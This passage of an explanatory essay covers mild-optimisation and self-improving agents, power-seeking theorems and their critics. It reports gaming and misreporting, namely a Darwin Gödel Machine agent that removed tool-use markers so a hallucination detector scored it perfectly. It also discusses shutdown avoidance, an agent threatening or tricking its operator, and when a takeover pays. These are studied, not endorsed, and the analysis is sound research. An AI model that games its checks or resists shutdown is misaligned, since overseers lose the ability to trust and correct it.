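Most of the benefit comes from the first step. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than 0.05 to the score and weakens the guarantee tenfold. The trade-off is much worse for tasks that people almost never manage, because the guarantee limits the chance of success as well as the chance of disaster. If one ordinary research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantiliser has at most a one in ten million chance of finding a cure on each attempt.

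Quantilising also addresses Armstrong's objection. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that maximising can be a very effective way to satisfice but isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilise. Hospital staff hardly ever write maximisers, so a quantiliser that imitates them would hardly ever write one either. This protection depends on whose behaviour goes into the base distribution. Engineers at an AI company routinely build more capable agents, so a quantiliser based on their behaviour could do so often.

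The base distribution is generally the weak point of quantilisers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that designers need one they can sample from many times without ever drawing a bad action, and that nobody knows how to write one down. A model trained on human actions is the natural substitute, but it adds its own errors. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilisers only when the base distribution gives every option the same probability. Such a distribution lacks the information about ordinary behaviour that Taylor's guarantee relies on.

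Taylor also showed that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten successive decisions with q at 0.1, each can make a harmful step ten times as likely, so a harmful sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing the whole sequence at once limits the increase to a factor of ten, but requires a base distribution over complete plans.

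Carey points out that the guarantee also requires the goal not to overlook unlimited benefits, though it may overlook harms. Suppose some ordinary plans do great harm and others do great unmeasured good that cancels it out on average. A quantiliser could discard the good plans and keep the harmful ones. If hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot got reward for leaning forward, and a standard learning algorithm made it lean until it fell over. The quantilisers, which learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, beat the standard algorithm on the true score in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantiliser did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a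 pinball game. Only the pinball game met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee.

Best-of-N sampling, a common way of using language models, has a similar limit. A model writes N answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. No answer can become more than N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so best-of-100 has the same limit as a 0.01-quantiliser. This limit gives little protection if bad answers were fairly common to begin with. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how the method also goes wrong when the scoring model is accurate only for typical answers, since picking the highest score favours answers it has overrated. The paper proposes lowering the scores of atypical answers.

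### Reward that ends when the door opens

An agent that fully maximises its reward can also have little use for power, if the period it is rewarded for ends before power could increase that reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes such an agent, called BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's reward.

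The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then all the reward the agent cares about is settled, so neither owning every factory on Earth nor an upgrade that took effect in the next episode would add to it. This is stricter than heavy discounting, which still gives later reward some weight. The agent could still gain from an improvement that increased its reward before the episode ended, but that allows much less growth.

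The design has a gap that Cohen's later magic-box argument also relies on. The agent might suspect that its reward is a number in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into having somebody change that number once the operator has left the room. Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that has to track the outside world while the door is shut should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

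With a severe enough penalty on memory, they prove that the agent will almost certainly, from some point on, plan only with hypotheses that give it no reason to interfere outside. The proof assumes that:

- the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the true behaviour of a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes
- among sufficiently accurate hypotheses, the dangerous ones always need more memory than the truth
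- nobody has tampered with the computer

The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The second is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues support it with their finding that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, but this does not show that every dangerous hypothesis needs more memory.

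The guarantee holds only "from some point on", so it doesn't cover the early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that its reward ends when the door opens long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, but they argue this only informally.

The operator remains within the agent's reach, so the agent might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets full reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. A less obvious problem is that the agent earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. If the operator asks for the design of a more capable AI, the agent has every reason to supply a convincing one, regardless of what happens when somebody builds it.

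## Programs that rewrite themselves

A satisficer or a quantiliser might improve itself if self-improvement were among the plans it accepts. In some other designs, self-improvement is the whole procedure, and a fixed score determines which changes a program makes to its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a very strict version in *Gödel Machines* (2003), in which a program may change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements about a formal system can be expressed within that system.

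### Rewriting only with a proof

The machine's utility function is typically the total reward it expects between now and the end of its life, with no discounting. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for earning reward and a second program, the proof searcher, which share its computing time.
2. Its memory contains axioms, statements that it takes as true. They describe its hardware, its own starting code, what its designers know about its environment, what each computation costs, and the utility function.
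3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, along with attempted proofs about them.
4. If it proves that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, the machine makes the rewrite. This can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine therefore has to prove that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching)

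This is the stopping condition, V₁ − V₀ > C + R, written into a program. Costs and risks don't appear separately because they already lower the expected utility of rewriting. The right-hand side also includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a rewrite has to be better than both waiting and doing nothing.

Suppose a machine earns 1 point an hour and has found a rewrite that would raise this to 1.5. Installing it takes 10 hours, during which the machine earns nothing, and further searching would find nothing better. If the machine has h hours left to run, rewriting earns 1.5(h − 10) points and keeping the current program earns h, so the rewrite is worthwhile only if h is more than 30.

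Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", provided that its axioms never lead to a contradiction. Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that switching to it now is better than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding every other rewrite that the searcher could produce, so the machine could not have found this proof if waiting for one of those were better.

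"Optimal" means only that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. The new program may be far from the best possible one. If a much better rewrite would take a thousand years to find and the machine has a hundred years left, a rewrite that makes it 1% faster can be globally optimal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. And if the axioms describe the hardware incorrectly, the machine could prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

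### When a Gödel machine would stop

One of Schmidhuber's cases closely resembles the stopping argument. He writes that a machine in some "uninteresting environments" gets the most reward "by becoming dumb". For example, it might earn reward by repeating one simple action forever, as quickly as possible. The proof searcher takes time the machine could spend on that action, so the machine may delete it along with most of its other software.

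Nothing threatens that machine, but another of his examples is a robot that can run out of petrol or fall off a cliff. It needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. Its reward is proportional to how long it lasts, which is at most 100 years, so its total reward has a maximum. A rewrite passes the test if it provably makes an early end less likely and its drawbacks don't outweigh that benefit. The robot therefore maximises its expected lifetime as a by-product of maximising reward.

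A Gödel machine can improve its hardware too. Schmidhuber suggests that one with a hundred-year life might spend ten years building faster computers. If it received no reward during those ten years, the work would be worthwhile only if it then received over 11% more reward per year, since the other 90 years would have to yield more than all 100 would have without the new computers. A machine that was certain to receive the maximum reward every year could never make up for the reward it lost while building.

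At maximum reward, the machine stops rewriting itself if it must prove that each change would be an improvement. In an alternative version, where ≥ replaces > in the inequality, it makes a rewrite as soon as it proves that the change would not make things worse, so it could go on making changes that gain nothing.

A Gödel machine can also stop well short of its optimum. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a constantly used subroutine is worthwhile, but proofs for other changes look hopeless. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a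 tool to a coding agent, which may help or confuse the agent depending on how its language model was trained.

No acceptance test avoids this problem completely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no computable test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if the candidate programs can depend on the test. For example, a candidate might run the test on itself and work well only if the test rejects it, which makes either verdict wrong. A Gödel machine with true axioms never accepts a bad rewrite, but as a result it rejects some good ones.

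Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived. The best-known system built on such agents drops the requirement of proof.

### Testing instead of proving

That system is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each new version of itself on a benchmark. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it: prompts, tools and a procedure for tackling problems. The model never changes, and the agent rewrites only the surrounding code. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent which gets better at coding tasks also gets better at recoding itself. Each round has four steps:

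1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's tests and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The chance that the system picks a given agent as a parent is proportional to

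1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where s is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth starts with about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight is also 0.05. Weak agents therefore get a chance to produce something useful, and the line leading to the best agent included two drops in score.

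The stopping argument does apply to this loop, because its rules exclude agents with a perfect score from being parents. If every agent in the archive had a perfect score, the system would have nothing left to modify.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard benchmark, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

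| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system's score on the full Polyglot set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It gave itself an editing tool that could replace specific text instead of overwriting the whole file, and it learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

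The fourth row of results is the most informative about self-improvement. When the starting agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench Verified still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 when improved agents made the changes. Only a little over a third of the gain therefore depended on using improved agents, and that share is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot.

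The gains also carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With the newer model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model.

### A perfect score from a broken detector

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes made up the use of a tool, including the results. For example, it might write that a program had passed all its tests when the model had not run any.

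To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Each agent attempted three tasks and scored up to 2 for avoiding imitation and using its tools.

One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0, after two modifications in its lineage, by removing the code that added the markers, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still invent results. The agent had instructions not to change the markers, and the researchers had hidden the detector's code because this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the code.

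This resembles wireheading, but it is not clear that the agent was trying to deceive anyone. The new code includes the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which could describe routine cleanup. Such an edit can be selected without any intent to deceive, because the selection process rewards an edit that keeps the detector from finding the fault just as it rewards one that fixes the fault. A loop that stopped at a perfect score would therefore have stopped with the fault still there.

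### The successors of 2026

An agent with a high score doesn't necessarily produce good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates a potential parent by the results of its whole line, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this method and gives each agent more evidence to learn from by letting it compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another line.

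With the same language model and a budget of 200 task attempts, the Mendel version raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley version raised it to 73.3%. On Polyglot, the Mendel version raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the Huxley version raised it to 77.9%. Liu and colleagues then tested the Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The starting agent scored 16.7%, the Mendel agent 26.7%, and the Huxley agent 13.3%, so the Huxley agent's large gain on Polyglot had not made it better at this other kind of coding.

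Other successors allow changes to parts that the original kept fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents, so the scoring method is fixed within each stage of a run but can change between stages. An agent that reached the maximum score in one stage might have plenty to gain in the next. The stopping argument assumes a fixed reward, so it would no longer apply to the run as a whole.

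In November, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the loop altogether. Their system, ELITE, has a language model propose several changes, builds each one separately, reads the resulting code and combines the parts that fit together. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs properly. They compared it with two systems that chose agents by their scores on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks:

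| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The systems guided by scores improved greatly on the benchmark that supplied the scores and hardly at all on the others. ELITE's results show that more general improvement was possible. But ELITE also gained 25.6 points on SWE-bench Pro without using any scores, so the other systems' gains there may not have come from overfitting to those 60 tasks. The contrast was weaker with a second language model, with which both score-guided systems gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, though Ren and colleagues ran each of them only once with that model.

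ELITE is a difficult case for the stopping argument because its loop has no reward that could reach a maximum. The language model proposes improvements because it is instructed to, and a perfect benchmark score would not stop it.

Selecting for a score can also have good side effects. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often successive agents exploited flaws in their reward on 38 test cases from a type of task that wasn't used for selection. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% and then 32% for later ones. The last figure represents only 12 of the 38 cases, and the paper doesn't identify which rewrites caused the decline. One possible reason is that this system keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes, which makes the score harder to cheat.

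### What brings the rewriting to an end

These runs ended at preset limits before the programs reached a genuine maximum. The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped after 80 rounds, the Mendel version after 200 task attempts and ELITE after ten generations. When the Mendel version finds no failed task to learn from, it skips the edit and runs another test. It would therefore stop rewriting itself if it reached a genuine maximum, but also if its tests were too easy to reveal its faults.

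The search can stop finding improvements first, as it did for the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that kept only its latest agent, and as it would for a Gödel machine whose remaining improvements were unprovable. Until one of these things happens, selection favours any change that raises the score, whether it improves an editing tool or removes a marker.

Cost is becoming less of a limit. The original run on SWE-bench Verified took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Ren and colleagues' shorter run of the same method, with a cheaper model, cost about $45, and ELITE cost $8.

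A Gödel machine calculates what it would gain by continuing to run, so it could have a reason to rewrite itself to avoid shutdown if its axioms cover that risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop doesn't make this calculation, so it has no reason to resist when researchers end a run.

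## An agent offered a shutdown option

Many arguments about AI risk concern agents that, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop, compare continuing to run with being shut down. In a common short version, such an agent will want to survive and gain power whatever its terminal goal. If that were true, the stopping argument would fail, because even an agent whose goal was fully satisfied would want to survive and gain power.

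The short version is false if taken literally, because an agent might want only to end its own existence and be able to do so immediately, as in Gallow's example. Bostrom's thesis covers only "a wide range" of final goals, so one unusual goal doesn't refute it. That leaves open how wide the range is and whether it includes a bounded reward that shutdown would leave fully satisfied.

### Two rooms and an off switch

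Some critics thought that people expect machines to seek power only because they imagine machines as being like humans. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tested this by studying agents that always follow the best plan for their reward. Their main illustration is an agent at a junction with three exits:

- One exit leads to a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave.
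- Another leads to a small room with two corners. The agent can stay in one corner for as long as it likes, but whenever it visits the other it has to come straight back.
- The last leads to a room with more options, where the agent can stay in either of two corners or move between them.

After leaving the junction, the agent can't return to it.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they imagine drawing reward functions at random, work out the best the agent could do from that state under each one, and take the average:

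POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V* − R)

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from that state onwards, and R is the reward for its current state, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. The results are:

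| Exit | What the agent can do there | Power | Chance that this exit is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nothing | 0.50 | 24% |
| Room with few options | Stay in one corner, or alternate between two | 0.58 | 29% |
| Room with more options | Stay in either corner | 0.67 | 47% |

Shutdown has a power of 0.5 because that is the average of one random number. In the room with more options, the agent can pick the larger of two random numbers, which averages two thirds. So the agent usually stays on, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. But shutdown is still the best choice about a quarter of the time.

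The tendency also depends on how much the agent values future reward. An agent that cares only about the next step chooses each of its three options one time in three, because the shutdown state and the entrances to the two rooms are equally likely to have the highest reward.

### What "most" means

These percentages depend on how the rewards are drawn. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider the family of versions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. They say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many versions favour it as oppose it.

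For example, suppose an agent can reach one outcome by shutting down and two by staying on, like Pac-Man's cherry and apple. If it has one favourite, relabelling the outcomes puts that favourite in each of the three places equally often, so the agent has to stay on to reach it in two cases out of three.

Two of the theorems, in simplified form, are:

- **More options mean more power.** If relabelling can match everything the agent could do from one state with something it could do from another, then the second state has at least as much power for most reward functions.
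- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, then going to the larger region is at least as good for most reward functions.

A further result is that agents that care only about long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one state when they could stay in others. Since they can't leave the shutdown state, they tend to avoid entering it. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the approach to satisficers and other agents that don't optimise.

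An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Gaining power can be a detour, like going home for a full toolbox when the screwdriver in your pocket is probably all you need.

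### A reward that shutdown leaves satisfied

The theorems describe what happens across the relabelled versions of a reward, while the stopping argument is about one given reward. If that reward is bounded and the shutdown state gives the maximum, no other state can give more, however many states the agent could reach by staying on.

An easily satisfied goal shows how this fits with the theorems. Suppose two of the three outcomes satisfy the goal completely, with a reward of 1, and the other is worth 0. There are three ways to assign these rewards. If shutdown leads to the outcome worth 0, the agent prefers to stay on. In the other two cases, shutdown and the best outcome of staying on are both worth 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. "Most" reward functions still favour staying on in the technical sense, because one of the three favours it and none favours shutdown, even though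 the agent is indifferent in the other two.

Whether a real reward works this way depends on what it pays after shutdown:

- If reward stops when the agent does, an agent that receives the maximum at every step has the most to lose. This was the position of the agent that controlled its own reward signal.
- If the goal is a lasting state of the world, such as a million paperclips in a warehouse, it can be just as well satisfied with the agent off. The agent then loses only the chance to correct mistakes and protect the result.
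- If shutdown itself earns the highest reward, the agent shuts down as soon as it can. It would have a use for greater ability only if somebody were keeping it running.

Designers could aim for the last arrangement, but training might not produce it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that is supposed to shut down but comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It might then stay on to keep taking those steps.

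### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Even for rewards that do favour staying on, it is a long way from avoiding shutdown to taking over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
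3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So he accepts the first claim about money and pursues some of it, but not by every means available. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which evidence for the first doesn't establish. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the usual argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions before it supports catastrophic resistance to shutdown.

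The bank example works because Thorstad has several goals. A machine whose only goal is making paperclips has no scruples to weigh against the money, so the step from the first claim to the second depends only on the resources and risks involved. The criticism is therefore weaker if real systems have goals that narrow. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely for capable systems trained on large amounts of human knowledge. He told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but its answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

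Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues use the word "power" for something harmless. An agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales has gained power in their sense. To conclude that it would disempower people, one has to know its goals and how far people stand in the way of them.

### Dreamland

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as entering a room.

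Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then people could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second reply, but defenders who make it give up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

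The same problem affects the example with three outcomes. Suppose the list of outcomes also recorded which of ten lights was on when the agent shut down. Ten outcomes would then involve shutting down and two would involve staying on, so if the agent's favourite were picked at random, it would involve shutting down five times in six. The probability would change only because the outcomes were described in more detail, since the agent and its situation would be the same.

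One defence of part of the theorem is that the differences between the outcomes of staying on usually matter to an agent's goals, whereas the colour of a light doesn't. That seems right, but it is an assumption about which goals agents have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such assumptions.

### One agent and its relabelled relatives

Thorstad's last criticism is that relabelling tells us little about how an actual agent will behave. He assigns these rewards to the states of the two-room environment:

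| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | 3 |
| Both corners of the room with few options | 2 |
| Both corners of the room with more options | 1 |
| Junction and both entrances | 0 |

This agent shuts itself down. If the rewards for shutdown and one corner of the second room were swapped, it would go to that corner instead. For an agent that cares only about long-run average reward, staying on is strictly better in about 72% of all possible relabellings, shutdown is strictly better in about 19%, and the two tie in the remaining 9%. So the theorem is right about the relabellings as a whole, but this agent's choice depends only on its own rewards, which are among the 19% that favour shutdown.

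The number of relabellings would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts this for agents that learn their values reasonably well. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he came close to having these values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of relabellings that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

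Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that some relabellings may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. But designers' choices can also strengthen the tendency to stay on. Companies build AI systems to do work, which the systems can't do when switched off, so ordinary rewards are likely to favour staying on more often than randomly relabelled ones would. If designers want a system that accepts being shut down, they probably have to deliberately design it that way.

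### Random desires

Gallow's quart-of-milk example showed that a simple errand can make self-improvement irrational. He also tested the thesis with random goals, which it seems to call for. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires assign a random score to every possible course of history. The scores all have the same expected value and are as likely to fall above it as below it. They are also independent, so knowing one score doesn't help predict another. He then asks which choices this agent is more likely to make than it would by chance.

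For any two options in a one-off decision, the answer is neither. Random desires are just as likely to favour the first as the second. With three or more options, or a series of choices, he finds three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** The expected utility of an uncertain option is an average over many possible histories, so it is seldom extreme enough to be the highest. In one illustration with three options, the most predictable has a 38% chance of being chosen and the least predictable 29%.
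- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it take the first prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two random scores, while changing them gives it one. If all the scores are drawn alike, it keeps its desires two times in three.
- **Having more choices later.** If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, waiting is better nine times in ten, because the favourite is probably among the nine.

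Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. He suggests that the bias towards leaving less to chance may even count against self-improvement, since an agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it is more intelligent.

The bias towards later choices isn't a bias towards survival either. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires will tend to prefer playing. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that predictions about AI need evidence about what future systems will want.

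The main weakness in this argument is that the even odds apply to single plans, while the thesis is about kinds of plan. If nine complete plans begin with an upgrade and one doesn't, the agent has even odds of preferring the tenth plan to any particular one of the nine, but it will still begin with an upgrade nine times in ten. Gallow's third bias allows for this when an upgrade adds choices, but an upgrade can also make choices more effective without adding any.

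Suppose an agent can turn a dial up or down by 1 each day for ten days, starting from 0. On the first day only, it can instead upgrade itself so that every later turn moves the dial by 5. Each of the three first moves leaves 512 ways to spend the other nine days. If the agent's desires are represented by an independent random score for each complete history, the upgrade is the best first move only one time in three, as Gallow's approach implies.

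The finding of no bias towards self-improvement depends heavily on the assumption that similar histories have unrelated scores, which few useful goals would satisfy. An agent that gives a reading of 8 a high score will usually give 9 a similar score. An agent whose goal is the highest or lowest possible reading always upgrades, because it can then reach 45 or −45 instead of 10 or −10.

In the dial example, the stopping argument still holds if the agent wants a reading of exactly 6. It can get that reading now with eight turns up and two down, but after the upgrade it could reach only odd multiples of 5, so upgrading would be a mistake.

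Another response to Gallow, *The Veto Variable* (2026), avoids random goals by deriving the direction of the incentive from premises about an agent's persistence. His doubts about how to distribute goals therefore don't apply. The paper concedes that knowing the direction without the size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### More resources rather than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only when compared with a specific alternative, so one promotes a goal by doing one thing *rather than* another. Promoting a goal can naturally be understood as making it more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing fails as the baseline when it is itself the best move, as it is for a job applicant who will get the post unless he pesters the employer.

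This changes the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none does promote almost any goal, but an agent would seldom face only those two options. People could prevent that situation by guaranteeing every agent a moderate amount, like a basic income. The dangerous version of the claim is that extreme amounts promote almost any goal better than moderate ones, which is false for many goals. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop, a million dollars is no more useful to him than one dollar.

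The words "right now" set a deadline. Without them, a strict maximiser could spend the million keeping a second shop open in case the first had run out.

He accepts that extreme resources could help with open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi. But, as in Gallow's example of the life of a billionaire, having them is different from trying to get them, and an attempt can fail disastrously.

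Sharadin also considers a different account, in which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If the world already fits the goal perfectly, nothing can promote it further, which is close to the premise the stopping argument requires. But taken strictly, this account implies that locking the warehouse doesn't promote the goal of having a million paperclips, because the count doesn't rise. Its supporters usually combine it with the account based on probability, so the agent can still promote the goal by making future losses less likely.

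### When power-seeking is predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney offers a more general way to compare staying on with shutting down. He treats the agent as having more power in a situation if it could bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes from there, rather than counting states.

An agent that has been destroyed can no longer affect the probabilities of different outcomes. If it survives, it can usually leave those probabilities the same by doing nothing, or change them by acting. Survival is then at least as good for any expected-utility maximiser that cares only about final outcomes. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a situation with strictly more options. If the extra options let the agent improve on the other situation in every direction,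 it is almost certain to choose the situation with more options.

He applies the same reasoning to information, including what an agent gains by improving its thinking to learn more from evidence it already has. But his result covers only information the agent can get without giving anything up, while the stopping condition also counts what the agent gives up to get it.

Many pairs of situations can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. An example adapted from Tarsney's proof compares two forms of power over ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12.

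| Agent | Expected utility from ruling one out | Expected utility from boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that has nearly secured a bounded reward resembles the easy-to-please agent. It wants protection against a few bad outcomes and would gain little from the power to bring about a rare, very good one.

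Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most maximisers would then seek power, unless doing so would lose them a lot of utility or their prospects without it are already very good. As with the agent whose reward could only be 0 or 1, a takeover has to offer better odds than carrying on. If absolute power would guarantee a utility of 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0, an agent that expects 0.5 without power should accept up to a 50% risk of failure, but one that expects 0.999 should accept no more than 0.1%. An agent near its maximum reward therefore has a reason to leave people in control as long as a takeover carries even a small risk. It loses that reason if it becomes capable enough to remove the risk, or if people's plans, such as switching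 it off next month, lower what it can expect without power.

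## An AI that distrusts its successor

An agent whose reward is far below its maximum could still have reason not to improve itself if it expects the improved version to have different goals. In the stopping condition V₁ − V₀ > C + R, this risk is part of R, the expected loss from what might go wrong.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this argument at length. The paper accepts the usual case for fearing advanced AI, which has three premises: a capable system can have almost any goal, systems with very different goals will still tend to seek survival and resources, and it is hard to align a system, or make it share its creator's goals. None of these premises requires the creator to be human, so an AI that builds something more capable than itself faces the same danger that people face when they build AI.

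### Bending and casting

In Salib's simplest example, an AI rewarded for making paperclips builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and that system starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the successor a copy of the creator's reward function doesn't solve the problem if the function credits each system only with the paperclips it makes itself, because the two systems would then compete for metal. The creator could avoid this by connecting both systems to a single reward function, so that they always receive the same reward.

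Salib argues that even this would not give them the same goals, because training can favour anything that accompanies the reward, as in Turner's example of the red object. Suppose the first AI was rewarded for making paperclips, made them by bending metal, and came to value the bending. Its successor, trained on the same reward, finds that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips and earns more reward, but to the first AI it is wasting metal that could have been bent. The first AI would try to stop it, and the successor, expecting this, would have a reason to attack first, so the first AI does better by never building it.

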